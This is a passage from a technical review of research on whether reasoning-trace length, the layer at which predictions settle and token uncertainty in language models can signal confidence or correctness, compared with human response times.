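These calculations treat the samples as independent. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) examines what such tests certify when the samples are correlated, as they might be if several answers continued from the same opening paragraph. Ten answers that share a mistake provide much less evidence than ten separate attempts. An observer with more access to the model can learn more from each attempt. The method in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the probabilities that each trace gives to all the possible answers, instead of a single sampled answer, so it can stop sooner.

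### Reasoning length and the letter-counting task

Most users ask a question once, so they have a single trace and cannot time a vote across several. The trace's length is easy to measure, and each token adds a step of computation. Whether length resembles decision time depends on why the trace is long. If the model stops when it has enough evidence for one answer, a long trace suggests weak evidence. But a trace can also be long because the question takes many steps to answer.

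In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) separated these influences with a task modeled on evidence-accumulation experiments. A language model sees one letter per turn of a conversation and has to say which of two target letters appeared more often. A running difference that goes up by one for the first target and down by one for the second solves the task exactly, and every letter counts equally wherever it appears.

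Xue and colleagues tested seven models that are small by current standards, each using at most 12 billion parameters per token. The basic version had 40 letters, split 22 to 18. Other versions had 20 or 60 letters in similar proportions, splits from 21–19 to 24–16, or some irrelevant letters mixed in. The models had to wait until the last letter before answering. They then answered from the same conversation, either directly or after up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

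When the models answered directly, their stated preferences scored, on average, no better than a 50–50 guess except at the two widest splits, 23–17 and 24–16. To find out why, Xue and colleagues estimated how much a target letter at each position moved the final preference. The last few letters had by far the most influence, the first had a little, and those in the middle had hardly any. After reasoning, letters at all positions had nearly equal influence, and the models gave the correct answer more support. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models went back through the letters and wrote out counts. This suggests that reasoning builds a total that direct answers lack, although the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether a hidden total already existed.

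Reasoning length rose markedly with the number of letters in every model. It also fell as the split became wider, but much less, and irrelevant letters made little difference. If the process ran to a bound, its duration would depend mainly on how strongly the letters favored one target. Extra letters in the same proportions would add little, because the process would often stop before reaching them. Yet the 60-letter sequences took more tokens than the 20-letter ones, even though their target counts differed by six letters rather than two. Length in this task looks more like the time needed to read through a list than the time needed to reach a bound.

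Two features of the task limit how far this result extends. First, even a perfectly efficient counter could stop only a little earlier when the split is wide. With 40 letters, the outcome is certain once one target has appeared 21 times, which happens after about 39 letters on average for a 21–19 split and about 34 for a 24–16 split. Second, the prompt stated the proportions in advance, such as 55 and 45 percent, which revealed how hard each question was. When difficulty is known, elapsed time carries no information about confidence in the drift-diffusion model.

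The experiment shows that the amount of work can be the main influence on reasoning length, but not that it always is. As with response time, comparing repeated attempts at the same question avoids most of this problem, though the model may still check its result more often in one attempt than in another.

Some of a reasoning trace's length may have little to do with work or doubt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on sentences that people find confusing and on simpler comparison sentences. Even for the simpler ones, the most common trace length was about 1,000 tokens, with a second peak around 3,000. This baseline is a little like non-decision time in people, but it is harder to subtract because it varies so much.

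Xue and colleagues also ran a version in which the models could answer before the last letter, which is closer to a person choosing when to respond. The models played ten 20-letter games in a row without reasoning and were told after each game whether they were right. They stopped early in about 12 percent of games. The researchers used this version to study learning, not the timing of early answers. Over the ten games, the models' choices became more concentrated on one option while the correct answer got less support, so their apparent confidence grew as their performance declined.

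### The point at which the answer stops changing

A model may reach its final answer well before it stops writing. In one of the letter-counting traces, the model counted the letters and then went through them again to check. Human decisions also have a stage after the choice, when late evidence can change confidence. Decision time in a language model could therefore run only to the point where the answer stops changing.

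A researcher can find this point by cutting a finished trace at regular intervals and making the model answer from each partial trace. Suppose a 2,000-token trace gives the answer 12 when cut at 200 or 400 tokens, and 15 at every later cut. The answer settled between 400 and 600 tokens, and the remaining 1,400 or more tokens were checking or repetition. The researcher can identify this point only in hindsight, because a later step could always have changed the answer.

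A forced answer may also misrepresent the state of the reasoning. A model that has counted half of the letters might answer from its partial count or make the same biased guess it would have made without reasoning. If its answer changes early, the model may have switched from guessing to calculating rather than weighed two options and switched between them.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty at every token of the trace instead of looking for a single point. It uses three measures, each applied to both the next token and the final answer that the model eventually gives. The first is the spread of probability over all the options. The second is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen option, and it is highest when p is 0.5. The third estimates how sensitive p is to small changes in the model's parameters,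 as a sign of how well the training data support that option.

They then summarize each curve by its average level early, midway and late in the trace, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. This gives 30 numbers per trace, which a simple statistical classifier uses to predict whether the answer is right. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and short logic puzzles (ProntoQA). The table gives the classifier's AUROC on questions that were not in its training data.

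| Model | Math problems | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek R1 (small version) | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.727 | 0.657 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.807 is the best of these ten results. The method works fairly well on the math problems, but it is close to chance on the logic puzzles for two of the models. Training the classifier also requires traces already marked right or wrong, whereas response time and reasoning length can rank answers without training. The traces come from different questions, so part of the AUROC may reflect question difficulty.

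Uncertainty was generally higher throughout the wrong traces than the correct ones, and it fell less steeply. (The paper's discussion states the opposite about the slope, but its abstract and detailed analysis both report a steeper fall in correct traces.) This pattern is roughly what one would expect if good reasoning accumulated support for an answer. But a decision process should accumulate evidence for the final answer, and uncertainty about that answer predicted correctness slightly less well than uncertainty about the next token. Wrong final answers even looked less uncertain than right ones by the measure based on the model's parameters. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that models may reach wrong answers that are familiar from training through less familiar steps.

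The prediction was already good after 300 tokens, with an AUROC of up to 0.801 on the math problems. Three hundred tokens may not be very early, since models without reasoning post-training can often finish a grade-school problem in about that many. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) found in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* that the most useful information comes late. They sampled 128 traces for each of 3,600 questions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained a small network to judge correctness from the token probabilities alone. When given only 64 tokens at a time, the network generally did better with tokens nearer the end of the trace.

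The two results are compatible, because a signal can exist early and still get stronger. The late improvement could mean that evidence for the answer keeps accumulating. But the model also generates its answer near the end, and the probabilities there may only reflect its confidence in the words it is generating. Neither study establishes when the answer became fixed.

### The layer at which a prediction settles

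Although every token passes through all the layers, the model's prediction can form at an early layer or a late one. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) use this depth as a measure of effort. After each layer, they convert the model's internal activity into probabilities for the next token, as the model itself does after its last layer. They calculate how far these probabilities are from the final ones on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

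They define a prediction as settled at the first layer where this distance is 0.5 or less. They call a token a deep-thinking token if its prediction settles in roughly the last 15 percent of the layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. The definition resembles the first time a running total reaches a bound, except that processing continues afterward and the distance could increase again. In an example trace, common words such as "and" settled early, while tokens that followed an operator such as "+" or "=" settled late.

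Chen and colleagues calculated the share of deep-thinking tokens in each response, using eight model settings and four benchmarks of difficult math and science questions. For each of the 32 combinations, they sorted the responses into five groups by this share and correlated it with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.687 and was positive in 30 combinations. The same analysis gave an average of −0.594 for the number of tokens and 0.605 for self-certainty, a measure based on how strongly a model's token probabilities favor some options over others. The share of deep-thinking tokens had a higher correlation than self-certainty in only 20 combinations.

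These correlations look stronger than they are, because each is based on only five group averages, which hide most of the variation between responses. They can also be unstable, as two of the paper's comparison measures show. Perplexity is a direct transformation of average log probability, so the two put the responses in the same order and should produce the same five groups. Yet their average correlations with accuracy were 0.219 and 0.527 (with perplexity reversed so that higher means more confident), and they had opposite signs in nine of the 32 combinations. The result for deep-thinking tokens also depends on the cut-off, and the relation with accuracy weakened when Chen and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.25 for one model.

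The measure did help to choose between responses. Chen and colleagues took 48 responses per question, kept the half with the highest share of deep-thinking tokens in their first 50 tokens, and held a vote among those. For GPT-OSS-120B on a 30-problem math contest, this method reached 94.7 percent accuracy, compared with 92.7 percent for a vote among all 48, and used about half the computation. The gain in accuracy is less than one problem, so the saving in computation is the more convincing result.

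Deep-thinking tokens don't behave like human decision time, even if they are a good sign of accuracy. People's slower answers are usually less accurate, while responses with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens tended to be more accurate. Because the measure is a share, a response with 200 deep-thinking tokens out of 1,000 also scores higher than one with 400 out of 4,000.

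## Whether reasoning length follows difficulty as human response time does

If reasoning length works at all like decision time, the questions that people answer slowly should also produce long reasoning traces. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving people and reasoning models the same problems. The version published in the journal PNAS in November 2025 covers seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, who is tallest?), intuitive judgments about everyday situations, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

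The researchers timed people to the millisecond and counted tokens for the models. They then compared each problem's average human response time with the length of DeepSeek-R1's trace for it. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation across problems within a task averaged 0.57. The correlation across tasks, using one average time and one average token count for each task, was 0.97.

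The correlation of 0.97 across tasks is imprecise because it rests on only seven points. Even if the tasks were a random sample of all reasoning tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to nearly 1. The correlation also depends heavily on the two extremes, since arithmetic took people the least time and models the least reasoning, while ARC puzzles took the most of both. The correlation within tasks is more relevant to confidence. It is 0.57, which means that human response time and reasoning length share about a third of their variation. It also varies by task, with a high of 0.89. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) gives the lowest value as 0.34, but *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) cites 0.27 for relational reasoning.

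### Three criticisms and the replies

PNAS published three critical responses in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. Hu and Wang summarize the exchange.

Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, which is meant to control how long the model reasons. Accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for sums as simple as 2 + 2. They concluded that it may have learned in training to write a lot, rather than adjusting its work to each question. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length captures the main dimensions of a problem's complexity. On this view, the trace for 2 + 2 shows only that a model writes some minimum amount for any question and more for harder ones.

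The reply works well for simple sums. Adding 200 tokens to every trace, much as non-decision time adds to human response times, would not change the correlation between token counts and response times. The accuracy result is also hard to interpret when the questions are easy. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalyzed the released data and had to leave out arithmetic because the reasoning models made no errors there, so more effort could not have helped. In his own experiment, Arthur found that more effort did improve accuracy on the hardest third of the problems.

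But Vankov and colleagues' alternative explanation is still possible. A model that has learned to write more whenever a question looks hard would also produce a correlation with human response time. Davidson points out that many reasoning models learn from rewards for correct solutions as well as from examples, so their trace lengths aren't pure imitation, which makes this explanation less likely.

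Yueqing Hu objected that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce its next words without faithfully describing the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to be faithful for its length to match the effort of human thinking. De Varda had already said in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. Their reply is a good one for a confidence signal, because response time doesn't describe anyone's thoughts either, but it is less help in explaining why a trace is long.

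Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues accepted this and described their result as a pattern to be explained. They claim a similarity only at the "rational" level, which concerns what solving a problem sensibly requires, rather than the procedure that people and models follow. This limits what the result can show about confidence. In the drift-diffusion model, slow answers warrant less confidence because of how evidence accumulates and why the process stops. That reasoning doesn't apply to reasoning models if they and people take longer over the same problems only because those problems have more steps.

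### Changing the effort setting

Yueqing Hu and Wang tested whether making models reason for more or less time changes how well their trace lengths match human response times. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven tasks, leaving out the ARC puzzles. Longer human response times went with longer traces in every combination of model, task and effort setting, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.91. At all three effort settings, the average correlation within tasks was just over 0.5 and the correlation across tasks was 0.89.

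Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model divides its tokens among questions, and that the effort setting only limits the total. The evidence is weak. On both kinds of arithmetic, average trace length was nearly the same at low and high effort. They acknowledge that an unchanged correlation is uninformative when the effort setting doesn't change the traces. Their statistical test still pools all six tasks, and four of its 12 pairs of correlations come from arithmetic.

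The test was also inconclusive. The Bayes factors for the three comparisons were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the results were about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it did. Under the convention Hu and Wang use, a ratio below 3 is weaker than moderate evidence.

More data also wouldn't make the correlation sensitive to a uniform change in trace length. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithms of token counts and response times, and doubling every trace adds the same amount to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The correlation can change only if the setting lengthens some traces proportionally more than others within a task.

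The better evidence against a fixed habit of verbosity comes from arithmetic. The study compared harder and easier versions of sums, such as three numbers instead of two, or sums that require carrying a digit. The harder version produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, though effort barely affected these traces, so this is closer to 16 comparisons made three times. Carrying reliably slowed people when sums were written in digits but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote reliably more when sums in digits required carrying.

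These results suggest that the models respond to fairly fine details of a problem. But carrying a digit is an extra step, so the added length may reflect work rather than doubt, as in the letter-counting task. In the data that Wang reanalyzed, reasoning length tracked the amount of work even across arithmetic problems that the models always got right.

### Models that learn from copied traces

Developers often make small reasoning models by distillation, training a "student" model on traces written by a larger "teacher". Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether students also learn how the teacher divides effort among questions. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with six students trained on its traces, six ordinary models of the same sizes and families as the students, and DeepSeek-V3, a large model without its own reasoning mode.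 They asked the ordinary models to think step by step and measured the length of the whole response. The table gives averages over the same six tasks that Hu and Wang used.

| Models | Correlation with human response time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six ordinary models | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Six distilled students | 0.34 | 90.0% |

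The students' trace lengths matched human response times much less closely than those of their teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Size could explain part of this gap, since DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and the largest student has 70 billion. But size can't explain why the students also matched them less closely than ordinary models of the same size did. The students were more accurate than those models, so a model can get better at answering while its trace lengths become less like human response times.

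Hu and colleagues explain the loss with what they call a linear inflation law. The students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the ordinary models, apparently whatever the task, so Hu and colleagues conclude that the students stretch their old responses by a fixed factor. That can't fully explain the loss, because multiplying every length by 2.44 leaves a correlation between logarithms unchanged, and the students would have stayed at 0.53. The factor describes averages, and the drop to 0.34 must come from changes in which questions get the longer traces.

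The paper also attributes human-like effort to reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that DeepSeek-R1 went through. The table gives only modest support for this, because DeepSeek-V3 and the ordinary models come fairly close to DeepSeek-R1 without reasoning post-training. Much of the match may have a simpler cause, such as harder problems taking more words to work through.

Other tests suggest that a distilled model can even write more for easier problems. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a benchmark of 40 tasks, each with 30 variants of increasing difficulty. Most of the ten reasoning models tested wrote more for harder variants, but the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrote more for easier variants of the language tasks. The researchers also joined two math problems into one and expected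 a trace about as long as the two separate traces combined, but none of the ten models passed this test.

Mazes allow a direct measure of how much work a problem requires, while human response time is only an indirect one. Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained models from scratch on step-by-step records, or traces, of A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm. They measured a maze's complexity by the number of operations A* needs to solve it. The models often wrote very long traces for trivial problems in open space. On mazes unlike those in their training data, trace length tracked complexity only loosely, and the few clear correlations appeared where the mazes were closer to the training examples.

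For models of this kind, *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.197 between the length of the model's trace and the length of the A* record on one type of maze, and 0.02 on mazes further from the training data. The paper describes the relation as practically absent, which overstates the case for the first type. The rank correlation there was 0.51, so longer searches did tend to go with longer traces, and a few extreme lengths may have lowered the ordinary correlation.

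Both papers suggest that trace length reflects how unfamiliar a maze is. If so, a long trace could still be a useful warning, because models tend to make more mistakes on unfamiliar problems. The maze models learned by copying traces, as distilled models do, so these results are less informative about models such as DeepSeek-R1 that also learned from rewards.

### Guesses, moderation and invented words

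In arithmetic and logic, a problem's form often indicates how hard it is, so a model could have learned to write more for forms that look difficult. Arthur therefore used abductive reasoning, choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" had to make something seem like part of the act. Participants chose whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or his phone had rung during a performance. The phone is the intended answer, but nothing in the item's form indicates that or how hard the choice is.

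The experiment had 160 such items, and each of 120 people answered 40. People took longer over longer texts, so Arthur removed the effect of text length from all the correlations. For seven reasoning models, the correlation between reasoning length and human response time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. It was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, but the difference was not statistically reliable. People were right 48 percent of the time on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong and 83 percent of the time on the rest. People and models evidently find some of the same items hard, but this experiment doesn't show that reasoning post-training is the reason.

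Arthur also let three of the models pick tokens partly at random and averaged over 10 or 25 traces per item. At the developers' recommended randomness settings, this raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. The correlation for DeepSeek-R1 also rose, but not reliably. A single trace is therefore a noisy measure of an item's difficulty, just as one person's response time is.

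Davidson extended the comparison to judgments with no correct answer. He showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The choice was easy when only one post contained a serious slur. When both posts had the same slur, or neither had any, people had to weigh details such as the topic and the replies. Davidson controlled the difficulty by choosing which posts to pair, so he didn't have to infer it from how long people took.

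People took about 31 percent longer when the two posts matched in this way. Six reasoning models also wrote 51 to 306 percent more tokens for these matched pairs. Davidson concedes that the models may have learned a general tendency to write more about ambiguous comparisons, but argues that length would still help a moderator find hard cases. The correlation between response time and reasoning length was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but it was 0.85 to 0.93 when he averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs.

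Models also tended to disagree with people more often when they reasoned longer. Depending on the model, it made the same choice as the person on 75 to 95 percent of the fifth of pairs where it reasoned least, but on only 51 to 63 percent of the fifth where it reasoned most, which is close to chance. This is useful for deciding which posts a human should review, but only one person judged each pair, so a disagreement could come from that person's unusual judgment as well as from the model's uncertainty.

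Reasoning length did not reliably follow human response time when the task depended on a feeling for language. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, used two Italian experiments with invented words. In one, people saw a real word and chose which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. The researchers gave the same items to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini with two versions of the prompt, which produced eight correlations between reasoning length and human response time. Only one was statistically reliable, a correlation of 0.28 for o4-mini.

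Even that one result could easily be luck, since eight independent tests would produce at least one reliable result about 34 percent of the time if there were no relation. But each experiment had only 50 items, so it would have missed a true correlation of 0.3 nearly half the time. The study is therefore evidence against a correlation as strong as the PNAS paper's average of 0.57, but not against one as weak as some of those for abductive reasoning. The models also agreed with people at chance or only slightly above it, so they may have been approaching the task differently.

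### What an average over questions leaves out

An implicit confidence signal has to say something about a particular answer. The correlations with human response time mostly concern questions, and averaging can make a weak relation look very strong. Suppose, hypothetically, that a question's difficulty accounts for 10 percent of the variation in single response times and 30 percent of the variation in single traces, and that the rest is unrelated noise. A single response time and a single trace then have a correlation of

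√(0.10 × 0.30) = 0.17

With averages over 100 people and 100 traces per question, difficulty accounts for 92 and 98 percent of the variation, and the correlation rises to

√(0.92 × 0.98) = 0.95

These numbers are close to Davidson's. He found that averaging over random groups of pairs did not raise the correlation, so the increase reflects real differences between kinds of question. But the averages contain almost no information about why one trace was longer than another for the same question. The correlation of 0.95 would be the same whether a model's longer attempts at a question were more accurate than its shorter ones, less accurate or equally accurate. So length can be a good measure of a question's difficulty without showing how sure the model is of its answer.

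On 400 ARC puzzles, Wang found that reasoning models' traces tended to be longer for puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But people and models differed when Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. Successful human attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than failed ones, while the models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones. In a separate analysis of six models, failed traces were about 31 percent longer.

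People took longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, the reverse of the usual link between speed and accuracy, probably because some people gave up. Among failed attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. When Wang adjusted for the number of edits, the extra time on successful attempts shrank by about half. Across puzzles, people were still faster on the ones they solved more often, so a long response time could reflect either a hard puzzle, which people were less likely to solve, or persistence, which was associated with success.

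The contrast between people and models was clearer in some tasks than in others. On intuitive reasoning, the estimates were in the same directions as on the ARC puzzles, but the human estimate was not statistically reliable. On relational reasoning, each model made only five to eight errors, and whether its failed traces were longer or shorter depended on how Wang analyzed the data.

These comparisons are also not quite the ones needed to judge whether time or length signals confidence. The released data don't identify the participants, so patient people may have spent longer and solved more. The data also contain only one trace per model for each puzzle, so Wang compared different models on the same puzzle rather than repeated attempts by one model. Testing whether a model's longer attempts are less reliable requires many traces from that model for each question, with every answer marked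 right or wrong.

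## How well reasoning length predicts a correct answer

Reasoning length can look like a good confidence signal just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It writes 500 tokens for each easy question and gets 95 right, and writes 3,000 tokens for each hard question and gets 50 right. Pairing each of the 145 correct answers with each of the 55 wrong ones gives 7,975 pairs. The correct answer has the shorter trace in 4,750 pairs and the longer trace in 250. The other 2,975 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUROC for predicting correctness from shorter length is therefore (4,750 + 1,487.5) / 7,975, or 0.78.

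Suppose a model's reasoning traces are all one length for easy questions and all a longer length for hard ones, and 50 of its 100 answers to the hard questions are wrong. Within each group, length predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.5. A user can identify the hard questions by length, which is useful when nothing else reveals them, but can't identify which 50 answers are wrong. Researchers usually calculate one AUROC over a whole benchmark, so even a high AUROC can come entirely from differences between questions.

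### Length compared with verbalized confidence

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025), presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, Devic, Peale and colleagues tested six reasoning models built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. They drew 1,000 questions from each of ten data sets. Eight are multiple choice, covering medical exams, science, general knowledge and predictions of people's incomes from census data. The other two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, require a short answer in the model's own words.

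Each model answered under three prompts, giving its confidence as a phrase such as "highly likely", as a number from 0 to 100, or as a probability for each of its five best guesses. The table gives the AUROC for the larger models, averaged over the ten data sets and three prompts.

| Model | Verbalized confidence | Short reasoning length | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, without reasoning post-training | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |
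| iw-SFT | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |

In the reasoning models, length predicted correctness about as well as asking the model how confident it was, but it was a much weaker predictor in the ordinary model. Making length a stronger predictor doesn't take much training, since iw-SFT learned to reason from only about 1,000 traces written by DeepSeek-R1. The trace lengths of distilled models like iw-SFT tend to match human response times poorly, but they can still help identify wrong answers.

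Individual results vary widely around these averages. With the phrase prompt, OpenThinker2's reasoning length had an AUROC of 0.851 on TriviaQA but only 0.596 on SuperGPQA, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. Devic and colleagues found that both length and verbalized confidence worked less well where the models were less accurate. This is a serious weakness because a confidence signal is most useful on questions that a model often gets wrong.

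An advantage of reasoning length is that it can be measured without asking the model for its confidence. Removing that request from the prompt changed the average AUROC of length by no more than 0.005 in the three larger models tested this way.

The combined signal is the sum of the two signals, after each is rescaled to have the same average and spread across a data set. It beat both signals in 110 of 120 cases, where each case is one combination of larger model, data set and prompt. Most of the exceptions were in the income predictions and NonambigQA. On average, the combined signal was about 0.03 better than the stronger of the two.

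Ties may account for some of this gain. Skywork-OR1 gave its numerical confidence only in multiples of 5, very often 85 or 95. Two answers that both got 95 are tied, and any finer measure that is better than chance will break most of those ties correctly. The method also requires a batch of answers, because you can't tell from a single trace of 2,000 tokens whether that is long for the data set.

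### Forking tokens and sequence probability

Devic and colleagues explain why length predicts correctness by pointing to what they call forking tokens. These tokens tend to appear at points in a trace where the model's next-token probabilities are spread over many options, so the text could easily have gone another way. Many are words like "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait". For each data set, the researchers counted how often the 50 tokens with the highest average spread appeared in each trace. Traces with more of these tokens were less likely to reach a correct answer.

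They compared this count with reasoning length and with sequence probability, the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens in a response. The table gives average AUROCs over the ten data sets.

| Model | Length | Forking tokens | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, without reasoning post-training | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.630 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.711 |

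A token count comes close to sequence probability without requiring access to the model's probabilities, but sequence probability itself depends heavily on length, because each additional token can only lower the sum of log probabilities. A response of 1,000 tokens with an average log probability of −0.2 scores −200. A response of 2,000 tokens averaging −0.15 scores −300, so it is rated less certain even though its tokens are more probable on average. The comparison therefore doesn't show how length would perform against a measure of token probability that doesn't depend on length.

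In OpenThinker2, counting a single well-chosen word did nearly as well, with an average of 0.724. The best word was "maybe" in seven of the ten data sets. This average is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best word for each data set by checking which answers were right.

The number of forking tokens rose with trace length, with a median rank correlation above 0.8 in both reasoning models. Traces may get long because the model keeps reaching points where it could continue in different ways. The correlation could also arise simply because longer texts contain more of most words.

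### Controls for difficulty and for training

To check whether length only reflects difficulty, Devic and colleagues gave OpenThinker2 10,000 math problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty. Within each level, shorter reasoning still predicted correctness better than chance, so differences between the levels probably don't explain the whole effect. But problems that GPT-4o rates as equally hard may not be equally hard for OpenThinker2, so the pattern in the 200-question example could also occur within a single level. The researchers acknowledge that other measures of difficulty might be more closely related to length.

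Training could also artificially create the relation between length and errors. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, has a model answer a question several times, then rewards answers that score above the group's average and penalizes those below it. It divides each reward or penalty by the answer's length, so a penalty of 1 is 0.001 per token for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens but only 0.00025 per token for one of 4,000. Per token, GRPO therefore penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones and rewards short right answers more than long ones.

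A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this division. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each method for about 200 steps. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO and to 0.585 with ordinary GRPO, so the bias isn't necessary for length to become more informative.

The gain is small, though, and more than two-thirds of the Dr. GRPO gain came from the two short-answer data sets. Both trained models also remained well below the larger reasoning models' range of 0.67 to 0.75. The larger models all learned directly or indirectly from DeepSeek-R1's traces and could have inherited a length bias from them. The experiment therefore does not show how much of their stronger signal comes from biased training.

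### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning post-training changes more about a model than the length of its traces. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, compares Qwen3 models of two sizes with reasoning turned on and off, and adds four models from two other families. Each of the eight model settings answered 1,171 problems eight times, which gave 74,944 samples. The problems come from three open-ended math benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

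Short length predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended math and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. The next table gives each model's figures on MATH-500 and on the other four benchmarks pooled. The last column comes from subtracting the loss Althoubi reports for each model.

| Model | Reasoning | MATH-500 | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.868 | 0.739 |
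| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.838 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.854 | 0.727 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | On | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | On | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Gemma-3-12B | None | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Gemma-3-27B | None | 0.929 | 0.709 |

On MATH-500, scores for how well length predicted correctness averaged 0.872 across the four reasoning settings and 0.878 across the four others. Gemma-3-27B scored highest, and according to Althoubi it had no reasoning post-training. He had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the link between length and correctness, and he counts that prediction as failed. He concludes that length can be a strong confidence signal without reasoning post-training.

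That conclusion holds for math. But comparing the same weights with reasoning on and off, which is the main strength of his design, gives slight evidence against it. In both Qwen3 models, length predicted correct answers better with reasoning on, by 0.011 to 0.030, on MATH-500 and on the other benchmarks. On the other benchmarks, length also predicted better in every setting with reasoning than in any setting without it. Chance could explain some of these small differences, but they don't support the idea that reasoning makes no difference.

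With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B still worked through MATH-500 problems in writing, averaging 1,200 tokens per problem, compared with 5,251 with reasoning on. Reasoning post-training had also shaped its weights, so turning reasoning off didn't make it equivalent to a model never trained to reason.

Althoubi describes length as the least portable of the signals he studied, because its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 between MATH-500 and the other benchmarks. "Portable" may be the wrong word, because using short length as a signal requires no fitting that would have to carry over to a new benchmark. The highest AUROC in the study, 0.965, also came from AMC, one of the benchmarks meant to be unfamiliar. Most of the drop probably comes from the multiple-choice questions. A cut-off in tokens would be hard to carry over, however, because Qwen3-8B with reasoning on averaged 4,896 tokens on MMLU-Pro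 and 16,058 on AIME.

### Hedge words and answer probability

Althoubi also counted hedging expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, fewer hedges predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of 0.807. When he removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. He interprets this to mean that hedge counts predict correctness only because they measure length. That would explain why forking tokens and length gave such similar results.

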